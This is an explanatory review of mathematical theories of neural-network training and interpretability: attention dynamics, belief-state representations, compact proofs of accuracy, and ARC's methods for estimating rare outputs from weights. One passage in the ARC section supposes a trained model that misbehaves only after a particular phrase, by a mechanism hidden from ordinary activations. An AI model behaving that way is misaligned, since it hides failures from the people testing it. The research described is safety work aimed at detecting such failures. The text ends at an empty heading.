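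Modular multiplication shows how much the interpretation of a network can depend on the mathematics used to study it. Networks learn this task too, but Gromov found no formula for the weights, and later researchers, who saw all frequencies at once, concluded that the algorithm was different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had used the wrong Fourier transform. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 4. For example, 2 × 4 is 2¹ × 2², which is 2³, or 3. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's embedding is again concentrated on a few frequencies, and the network multiplies using the same kind of rotation that other networks use to add.

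## How far do derivations reach into transformers?

The proofs about modular addition omit attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. A theory that leaves out attention cannot explain how a language model uses context.

### Why attention is harder than an embedding table

An attention head scores every earlier token by how well it matches the current one and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then copies in a weighted average of what those tokens hold. If x_s is the vector of token s, the head adds

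Σ A_ds V x_s, with A_ds = e^(x_d·Wx_s) / Σ e^(x_d·Wx_r),

to the residual stream of token d. The matrix W determines where the head looks, and the matrix V determines what it copies. The function that turns scores into weights is called the softmax.

Word2vec's loss depends on the weights only through inner products of word vectors, and on the text only through pair frequencies. Neither simplification works for attention. The matrix W, which sets the attention scores, appears inside an exponential and a fraction, so changing one token's score changes the attention given to every other token. Attending to a token lowers the loss only if the matrix V copies something useful from it, so the gradient of each matrix depends on the other. Attention's output also depends on all the words in the context together. A vocabulary of 3,000 words has 9 million pairs but about 10⁶⁹⁵ possible contexts of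 200 words, too many to tabulate their frequencies.

Theorists therefore have to simplify. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists simplifications made in earlier work. Some studies used artificial languages, some left out position information or the residual stream, and others froze part of the network or trained its components one after another. Another common simplification is to drop the softmax, which gives "linear attention".

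### Position or meaning

A head can select tokens by their position, such as the previous word, or by their content. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024), Cui, Behrens and colleagues calculated which of the two gives a small head the lower loss. Their "sentences" consist of two random vectors. The head must imitate a target that mixes these vectors, partly in proportions fixed by position and partly in proportions that depend on content. Cui and colleagues kept the softmax but did not train V, and they reduced W to a single trainable vector q. The score between two tokens is then proportional to the product of their overlaps with q.

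The first token's vector also contains a position vector p, and the second token's contains −p. If q points along p, position raises a token's score with itself and lowers its score with the other token. For example, scores of 0.2 and −0.2 give weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If q instead points along the direction used to compare contents in the target, the weights depend on the contents.

Cui and colleagues calculated the training loss of both solutions in a limit where the number of training examples and the dimension of the vectors grow together. Random fluctuations average out in this limit, and the loss depends on only a few numbers, such as the overlap between q and p. For a wide range of targets, the positional solution has the lower loss when there are few examples per dimension, and the content-based solution has the lower loss above a threshold. The threshold is higher when the target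 relies more on position. The population loss does not depend on the number of examples, so analyzing it would not reveal this switch.

Gradient descent in 1,000 dimensions ended close to the predicted values, but each run started right beside the solution being checked. For the content-based solution, it started from the correct answer. From random starts, training reached one solution or the other, or got stuck elsewhere. The calculation therefore identifies the lowest point of the loss but doesn't predict which mechanism a head will learn.

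### Learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) derived how a network with one linear attention head acquires this ability for linear regression. Each prompt contains N pairs of x and y, related by a rule that changes from task to task, and ends with a new x whose y the network must predict.

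In the simplest case, x and y are single numbers related by y = mx. Linear attention multiplies parts of the prompt together, so it can compute the average of xy over the examples, which is about ms, where s is the variance of x. The network multiplies this average by a learned weight a and by the new x, so it predicts about amsx, which is correct if a = 1/s. The weights therefore store a way to estimate m from the prompt rather than any particular m. With few examples, the average is noisy and the best a is smaller than 1/s. For N examples it is N/((N + 2)s), which is 0.9 when N is 18 and the variance is 1.

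The weight a is the product of two trained weights, as in a deep linear network. If they start out equal, a again follows the logistic equation,

da/dt = 2cs²a(1 − a/a*),

where a* is the final value and c depends on the learning rate and the number of tasks. The variance enters twice because it scales both the average of xy and the squared size of the new x. With several input directions, the network learns a direction with twice the variance about four times as fast, and the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus.

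The directions evolve independently only under strong assumptions: the inputs are Gaussian, the prompts are long, the loss is squared error, and the input covariance, tasks and weights share the same eigenvectors. In simulations of this setup, the final weights matched the formula to within about 0.01, and the loss closely followed the predicted curve.

Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in attention-only models with a softmax. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how many directions a matrix substantially uses. In models with two to four layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning appeared. It did not dip in a one-layer model, which fails at the task. This fits the idea of staged learning but doesn't test the formula, which doesn't predict when the dips occur in these models or how deep they are.

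### The first steps of training on real text

Im and colleagues keep the softmax, several layers and real text, but limit their theory to the start of training. Their network has one attention head per layer, no MLPs, and a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Its weights start at or near zero, and Im and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by the leading term of its gradients.

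The approximation works because the matrices start to move one after another. With all weights at zero, the network gives every word the same probability, and only the output matrix O, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next word, has a nonzero gradient. V cannot affect the loss until O passes on what it copies, so V first moves at the second step. W first moves at the third, once the head copies something. After t steps with learning rate η,

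O ≈ tη B, V ≈ ½t(t − 1)η² ΦᵀBᵀ,

while W is proportional to η⁴ times a third matrix, Q. At η = 0.005, the factors after five steps are 0.025 for O, 0.00025 for V and only about 0.00000002 for W.

B, Φ and Q are statistics of the text. B records how often one word directly follows another, and Φ records how often one word appears anywhere before another. Multiplying B by its own transpose shows which words tend to follow the same words and are therefore interchangeable. Q combines all of these, and makes a token attend to the earlier words that, after passing through V and O, best predict the next word. In a collection of children's stories, B links "red" to "ball" and "truck", interchangeability links "happy" to "sad" and "excited", and Φ links "fish" to "pond" and "lake".

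Im and colleagues trained a three-layer network on these stories, using the 3,000 most frequent words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the cosine similarity between the calculated and learned matrices stayed at or above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At ten times that rate, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value when every word is given equal probability, to 5.35.

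This match extends far beyond what the theorem guarantees. For three layers, 200-word sequences and the lower learning rate, the theorem's conditions cover only the first five steps, while 100 passes take 3,200 steps. At the higher rate, they do not cover even the first. The proven error bound is also loose: for W, after five steps, it is about a thousand times the factor in front of Q. As with the word2vec formula, the evidence that the calculation describes a real training run is mostly experimental.

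The formula for W is accurate, but W has little effect on the loss at this stage. Im and colleagues removed the predicted component from one matrix at a time in the network trained at the higher rate. The loss rose from 5.35 to 8.29 for O and to between 6.2 and 6.5 for V, depending on the layer, but never above 5.36 for W. The theory explains this, since W grows much more slowly than the other matrices. The derivation therefore describes where the heads attend at a stage when this barely affects the loss.

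They also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLPs and many heads per layer. Its matrices differ in size from those in the formulas, so they compared which tokens the model and the formulas treat as related. The agreement was strong in almost every layer early in training, then faded, starting with the earlier layers. Some of this fading was to be expected, because the formulas give every layer the same weights and so cannot describe layers that perform different steps, as in the two-step inference from Dallas to Austin. The theory also gives each word its own dimension, so it leaves out the compression that helps produce the circle of months in word embeddings.

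### What a perfect predictor has to know

Theorists can also work out what any perfect predictor of a given source must keep track of, without analyzing gradient descent. They describe the source as a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. A predictor receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities, together called its belief, after every token.

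Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B, and the predictor starts with even odds. It sees a token that state A emits with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the belief becomes 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The source then has a 10 percent chance of switching states, so the probability of A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

and that of B is 0.26. The predictor now expects the same token again with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. If the token does appear again, the belief in A rises to 0.84. If the opposite token appears instead, it falls to 0.43. Seeing the two tokens in the reverse order would have left it at 0.57, so counting tokens is not enough.

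With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every sequence of tokens leads to some point, and for many sources the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that this pattern would appear in a transformer's activations. They trained a small transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the 64-dimensional residual stream. They found a close copy of the fractal on a plane within it.

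Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the paper includes several controls. A regression fitted to a fifth of the data also worked on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences collapsed the pattern to a point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone.

In Mess3, however, different beliefs always imply different predictions for the next token, so a network that represented only its next prediction could produce a similar picture. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with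 an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. But the beliefs appeared only when the experimenters combined the activations of all the layers. The last layer needs to represent only the next prediction.

The theoretical argument is also weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single state, so at the optimum that state must contain all the information in the belief. But a transformer can look back at the whole context at every token. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for transformers the result only motivates a hypothesis.

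### Fitting the update to attention

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, starting each update from the previous belief, but an attention head processes all the tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives an update that a head could compute instead, which starts from the belief without any context and adds a separate correction for each token, based on what that token would reveal on its own.

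In the two-state example, the latest token shifts the probability of A by 0.24. Because the state may have switched since an earlier token, each step back multiplies the shift by 0.8, so the same token one place earlier contributes 0.19. After two identical tokens, adding the shifts puts the probability of A at 0.93 instead of the correct 0.84. After three, it gives 1.09, which is too high to be a probability. A later part of the network has to correct these errors, and in the trained transformers the MLP did so.

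For Mess3, the formula predicts that the attention weight on earlier tokens is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each step back, whatever the tokens are. Here x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The vectors that the head copies should point towards the corners of a triangle, one for each kind of token. Both predictions held for a transformer trained with x = 0.15, which gives a factor of 0.55.

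If x is greater than 1/3, the factor is negative. The source then changes state so often that a token is evidence for one state after an even number of steps and against it after an odd number. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot represent this alternation. As the theory predicts, transformers with one head had an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions. In transformers with two heads, the heads copied opposite vectors and together produced the alternating pattern. Few interpretability results derive the number of components a network needs from the statistics of its data.

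The derivation depended partly on measurement, though, because Piotrowski and colleagues had seen the shrinking weights in trained networks before they assumed that the head implements the formula. The formula fits best when tokens are only moderately informative, and it cannot explain the source with the third bit, where a token before the latest one gives no information on its own about what comes next. The researchers also did not derive what the MLP does.

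### Several sources at once

A belief about a complicated world could need very many dimensions. Suppose two sources have two hidden states each. Together they have four joint states, and a general belief about those takes three numbers. If the sources are independent, two numbers are enough. For example, if one source is in its first state with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.6, both are in their first states with probability 0.42.

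In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer represents one belief about the joint state of several sources or a separate belief about each source. They ran five sources in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the data showed that there were five sources. Both forms allow perfect prediction, but the joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need only ten, two per source.

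After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint form would have required 135. The five sources also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, but a model with 480 gave similar results. The separation began in the embedding table, where the network sorted the 432 symbols by the hidden outputs they stood for.

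### One task, two architectures

Optimal prediction determines what information a network needs, but networks with the same loss can still arrange that information differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) shows this with networks that observe a walker on a square grid and predict its next move. The walker moves at random but has to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. To predict optimally, a network needs only the walker's position and the number of steps taken. For example, if the walker has to return to its starting point and is two squares to the right of it after eight steps, the next move is left with probability 34 percent, right with 17 percent, and up or down with 24 percent each.

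In the trained transformers, the first attention layer produced a small map. The head attended about equally to all moves so far and copied opposite vectors for opposite moves, so their average gave the walker's displacement divided by the time. This form suits attention because a head's weights add up to 1, so it naturally computes averages. A separate component recorded the time. These coordinates explained 86 to 99 percent of the variance in the activations at that point in the network. The map was nearly the same in networks trained on different versions of the task, such as one with two possible endpoints. Only the later layers turned it into predictions for each version.

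The loss alone does not determine the geometry. The experimenters also trained 60 recurrent networks, which reached the same optimal loss. The experimenters could decode position and time from these networks too, but both were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage.

Even within one architecture, a perfect predictor does not have to store its beliefs in a form that linear regression can find. In their 2024 paper, Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Trained transformers do represent them linearly, but this is an experimental finding that optimality cannot explain. The data also don't determine a unique set of hidden states, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data. Shai and colleagues expect networks to use the smallest one.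 They showed by regression that the beliefs are present, but did not test whether the network uses them to update its predictions.

### When prediction is not optimal

The theory describes perfect predictors, but language models predict imperfectly. In one of the five-source experiments, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. A token that looks surprising for one source may then be noise, in which case it carries no information about the other four. This makes the beliefs about the sources depend on each other, so a network that keeps them separate loses accuracy.

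At every noise level, the networks nevertheless compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20 percent noise, the activations stayed close to this compressed form. With more noise, they later spread into more dimensions, and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. A theory of optimal prediction can describe both forms, but only a theory of training could explain why the less accurate one comes first. Deep linear networks also learn a few strong directions first, which may be part of the reason, but Shai and colleagues did not derive the effect.

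A hidden Markov model can describe any natural-language text if it is allowed infinitely many states, but nobody can write that model down or calculate the beliefs to look for in a transformer. Those beliefs would also need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress them. The 2024 paper leaves open which distinctions would survive this compression.

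## Can reading a trained network's weights give guarantees?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from running networks on samples of inputs. A small group of researchers starts from trained weights, as reverse engineering does, but calculates how the network behaves over a whole distribution of inputs. Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that wants to detect behaviour too rare to appear in samples.

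### What samples miss

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one input in ten million. A test on a million random inputs has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, but over a billion requests the failure will occur about a hundred times. If N random samples contain no failure, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/N. Gradient descent also cannot correct a failure that never occurs in the training data. A rare failure can also become common if the inputs change after the test.

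ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. A catastrophe requires three conditions at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the network's internals show that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing the catastrophe itself would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the separate estimates would be the same and the true probability of a catastrophe would be a trillion times higher.

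*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating how often small transformers produce a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the output, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects the estimate for this. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extends it to the rare cases. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability if the search misses inputs that cause the output, which is most likely when those inputs are unusual.

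### An autoencoder trained without activations

Researchers normally train a sparse autoencoder on billions of recorded activations. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson, in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, showed that for a restricted kind of network, one can calculate an autoencoder's loss without recording any. Each layer of their network has the form

f(x) = Ax + w ψ(u·Ax),

where A is a matrix, u and w are vectors, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The layer is linear except in one respect: it takes a single number, u·Ax, applies ψ to it, and adds the result in the direction w. An ordinary layer with n units is equivalent to n of these steps, each of which computes one unit.

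They also assume that the activations entering the layer have the form

x = Bz + Gaussian noise.

The entries of z, called latents, are independent and have known distributions. The columns of B are feature directions, so x is a sum of independent features plus noise. The goal is to describe the layer's output in the same form, with new latents and new directions.

For this they use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder assigns each activation vector a probability distribution over the latents, Q(z|x), instead of a single list of values. Its decoder assigns each list of latents a distribution over activations, P(x|z). The loss for one activation vector is

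L(x) = KL( Q(z|x) ‖ P(z) ) − average of log P(x|z),

where the average is over the encoder's distribution. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from P(z), the distribution the model assumes for the latents in general. The second is large when the decoder considers the true activations improbable.

Training needs the average of L(x) over all activations, which researchers would usually estimate from samples. Here they can calculate it, because each part of the loss depends on only a few weighted sums of the activations. Each of these is a weighted sum of independent latents, plus noise and a term from ψ. Convolution gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities by adding them one at a time. For example, 30 latents that are each 0 or 1 have about a billion combinations, but their sum has only 31 possible values.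 If each latent is 1 with probability 0.1, the calculation correctly gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that all 30 are 1, which would never appear in a sample of feasible size. The nonlinear function adds little difficulty because it acts on a single number, which the calculation only has to track alongside the others. The model of the output has the same form as the model of the input, so the procedure can continue to the next layer.

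The loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder is a special case. Suppose the encoder is certain about z, the decoder's distribution is Gaussian around the reconstruction x̂ with variance ρ, and each latent has an exponential distribution with density μe^(−μz). The negative logarithm of the Gaussian is ‖x − x̂‖²/2ρ plus a constant, and that of the exponential is μz plus a constant. Adding them gives

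L(x) = (1/2ρ) [ ‖x − x̂‖² + 2ρμ Σ zⱼ ] + constant.

The expression in brackets is the sparse autoencoder loss from earlier, with α = 2ρμ. Penalising the total activation therefore amounts to assuming that features are independent and exponentially distributed. Features that often occur together, such as "red" and "square" in the earlier example, violate the independence assumption.

The running time grows polynomially with the number of latents, the number of dimensions and the precision, but exponentially with t, the number of weighted sums the encoder uses for each latent. The program stores each distribution on a grid. The terms that take the most computation involve two latents and the nonlinear direction, so their grid has 2t + 1 dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the grid has a million points for t = 1, ten billion for t = 2 and 10¹⁴ for t = 3. A standard ReLU encoder needs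 only t = 1, because each latent depends on one weighted sum. The method does not apply to a TopK encoder, because whether it keeps a latent depends on all the others.

Christiano and colleagues call the method's applicability "currently fairly narrow" and list several obstacles. Many distributions are not close to a sum of independent features. A layer with 1,000 units requires 1,000 steps, each step adds error, and there is no useful bound on the total. The method can fail even when the layer leaves its input unchanged, because the best autoencoder does not exactly reproduce the distribution of two on-off features whose directions are separated by a small angle.

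The loss is also poorly suited to rare events, which were the reason for the work. If the true probability of an event is one in a million and the model estimates it as one in a trillion, the cross-entropy increases by only about 0.00001. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of their most important open questions. Their theorem shows that such a calculation is possible, but they did not apply it to a trained network.

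### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues reverse-engineered a small trained transformer and used the explanation to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and on average the copies answered 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly.

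Reverse-engineering one copy showed that its head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. Given 5, 12, 30 and 31, the head puts about 77 percent of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so the network outputs 31. Measurements on the other 150 copies showed the same mechanism.

Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program takes the network's weights and returns a number, and the theorem guarantees that this number is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero is valid and requires no computation, but its bound is useless. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations.

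With an explanation, the program can skip most of this work, but it has to use the worst case for every detail of the network it skips. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values instead of removing them.

The most successful shortcut works because attention computes a weighted average. For any input, simpler ones can be formed from its largest number, its last number and one of the others. If the network is correct on all of these simpler inputs, it must also be correct on the original. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This cuts the work to about 34 million operations and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 percent, averaged over the 151 networks.

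Shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers and bound different parts of the network separately. They rely on the full explanation and give much weaker guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
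| Pairs of numbers, with coarser approximations | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The averaging trick shows how understanding a network can improve a bound. Suppose two parts of a network depend on the same input number. If the number is 0, they contribute −10 and +10 to the correct answer's score, and if it is 1, they contribute +10 and −10. The total is always zero, but adding the two worst cases gives a bound of −20. The program can avoid this by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the other before it looks for the worst case. A researcher must first know which parts vary with which inputs. In the table, the trick doubles the guarantee without making the proof noticeably longer.

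Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee depends on how accurate the explanation is. Some of the short proofs assume that the attention scores depend only on the size of each number. These proofs usually gave better bounds for networks where the assumption was closer to the truth, but even for the kind of proof with the clearest trend, this explained only 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. A compact proof is a stricter test than checking whether a circuit works on its own, because the proof must account for everything the explanation leaves out. The permutation-group proofs described earlier use the same method.

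A compact proof is also easier to apply to other networks than an attribution graph is. The theorem holds for any weights, so researchers can run the same program on a network trained from another seed. The resulting bound is always valid, though it may be weak. For the 95.3 percent proof, the bound varied little across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

The main obstacle to proving guarantees for larger networks is that small errors accumulate. Attention scores are computed by multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the errors were small, but their worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Random errors mostly cancel. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow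 for 100 unless someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation. They encountered this problem in a network with a single layer, and deeper networks have many more places for errors to combine.

These proofs are also far from ruling out rare failures. The networks answer about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs incorrectly, but a guarantee of 95.3 percent accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers. To show that a network fails on at most one input in a million, a proof would have to account for almost every input, and so far only the brute-force check does that. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens, as ARC has done.

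### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC wants to calculate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. It conjectures that this is possible for every network, given a suitable description of the network's structure, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. The description is for a computer program, so it doesn't have to make sense to people, and it may be as large as the network itself.

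ARC calls such estimates "mechanistic" because they rely on deduction. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but running the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs gives 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would have to estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, because nothing deduced from the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

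In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved the goal for one class of networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights (the state of a network before training) and Gaussian inputs.

For a single unit, the calculation is exact. If a unit applies weights of 3 and 4 to two independent standard Gaussian inputs, their weighted sum is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. After a ReLU, its average is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by 0.03. In later layers the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the program describes them by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The program calculates each layer's cumulants from those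 of the previous layer. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but is more accurate. With cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though they expect it to extend to others such as the ReLU. The result is about the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate for any particular one. In this respect it is weaker than a compact proof, which gives a guaranteed bound for a specific network.

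ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tested ReLU networks of width 256 and took the average over 17 billion samples as the correct answer. Given the same number of arithmetic operations, its best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the methods did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four. According to the paper, they also often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

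The results for rare events are more relevant to ARC's purpose. In networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input was greater than 3, and estimated how often this happened. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. Their method's estimates had a relative error below 30 percent for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000, and beat every alternative tested for events up to nearly 100 times rarer than that.

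This is good evidence that a calculation can measure what samples miss. But a large output from a random network is in the tail of a fairly smooth distribution. A trained model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase could be very different, because training may have created a mechanism that can't be detected from ordinary activations.

Since the estimates are differentiable, gradient descent can also minimise them directly. Wu and colleagues used this to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. They think this may be because their method is reliable only for random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns.

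### Deeper networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. For K = 3, going from 2 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 4,096. The constant depends on K, so increasing K by tracking higher orders does not always help.

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd started a contest to find better methods and allowed contestants to use sampling. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling.

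*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of the contestants' write-ups, suggests why. It cites measurements in which the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. A small error in estimating a mean in one layer passes to the next at almost full size, so errors accumulate across layers. But the survey covers only published methods, and the leading contestants published nothing. For the second round, the organisers reduced the depth to 16 layers and increased the width to 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers L/n in the conjectured formula from 1/8 to 1/64.

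### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their activations stay close to Gaussian, so a few low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular high-order cumulants much more important, and there are too many high-order cumulants to track them all. ARC therefore proposes to build a description of the relevant structure during training and update it at every training step. In 2025 it reported partial progress for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights.

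ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how difficult the general problem is. The best-studied networks read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. With two numbers, this means finding the smaller one. The network for that task has 10 weights, and its output depends on which side of a boundary the point (x₀, x₁) lies. The correct boundary is the line x₀ = x₁. From the weights, ARC calculated that the network's boundary deviates from this line by a tiny angle. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the gap between the two boundaries as a fraction of the full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs to measure the error rate as precisely.

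The same approach becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of linear pieces to check can grow exponentially with depth. For a network with 32 weights and lists of three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The method has so far failed on a network with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC found a unit that keeps track of the largest number so far and others that do the same while leaving one number out. But most of the other units have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and it could not turn its partial explanation into an estimate that competes with sampling. Even matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

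Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *returning to arc* that the programme depends on two assumptions. One is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. For now, the only way to find out how often a large model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of problem is to run it on such problems and count its successes.

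## Why do researchers disagree about which approach to pursue?

Researchers disagree mostly about what to work on next, and few reject the other side's results. Their choice depends on how soon they expect AI systems to become dangerous and how far they think findings about small networks carry over to large ones.

### The case for a theory

Simon and colleagues compare a mature theory of training to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would describe what all networks have in common, mostly through aggregate quantities. Interpretability researchers would work out the mechanisms of particular models.

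The best reason to expect general laws is that very different networks often end up alike. Simon and colleagues cite image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and evidence that as language models improve, their representations become more similar to those of vision models. If a network's design makes little difference, a theory can ignore most of the design. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that this convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. The networks that predicted a walker on a grid also give reason for caution, because transformers and recurrent networks reached the same loss with differently organised representations.

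Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as "largely a qualitative science" that depends on human judgement. That description fits the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them. The work on modular addition was more quantitative, because researchers replaced most of an MLP with formulas and measured how much the loss rose. Some interpretability researchers also want firmer foundations. Simon and colleagues point to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities.

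They propose that theorists test four assumptions behind much of interpretability research:

- Linearity: features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Locality: a feature or circuit belongs to a particular part of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones.

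Progress on deriving linearity, locality, sparsity and compositionality from the training loss has been uneven. The theorem about classifiers gives conditions under which linearity holds at the optimum. The margin theorem for modular addition derives a kind of locality, in which each unit handles a single frequency. The toy models of superposition assume sparsity, so they aren't evidence that natural-language features are sparse. The transformers that tracked five sources separately provide experimental evidence for compositionality, but not a derivation of it.

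Theory has also started to become useful in practice. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, so engineers would normally have to search for it again at every size. The best rate stays nearly constant under the scaling that Yang and Hu derived for infinitely wide networks that learn features, so engineers can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Simon and colleagues say that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths. This success is also in predicting how to train a network, which is different from predicting what the network will represent.

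### Objections to the theory programme

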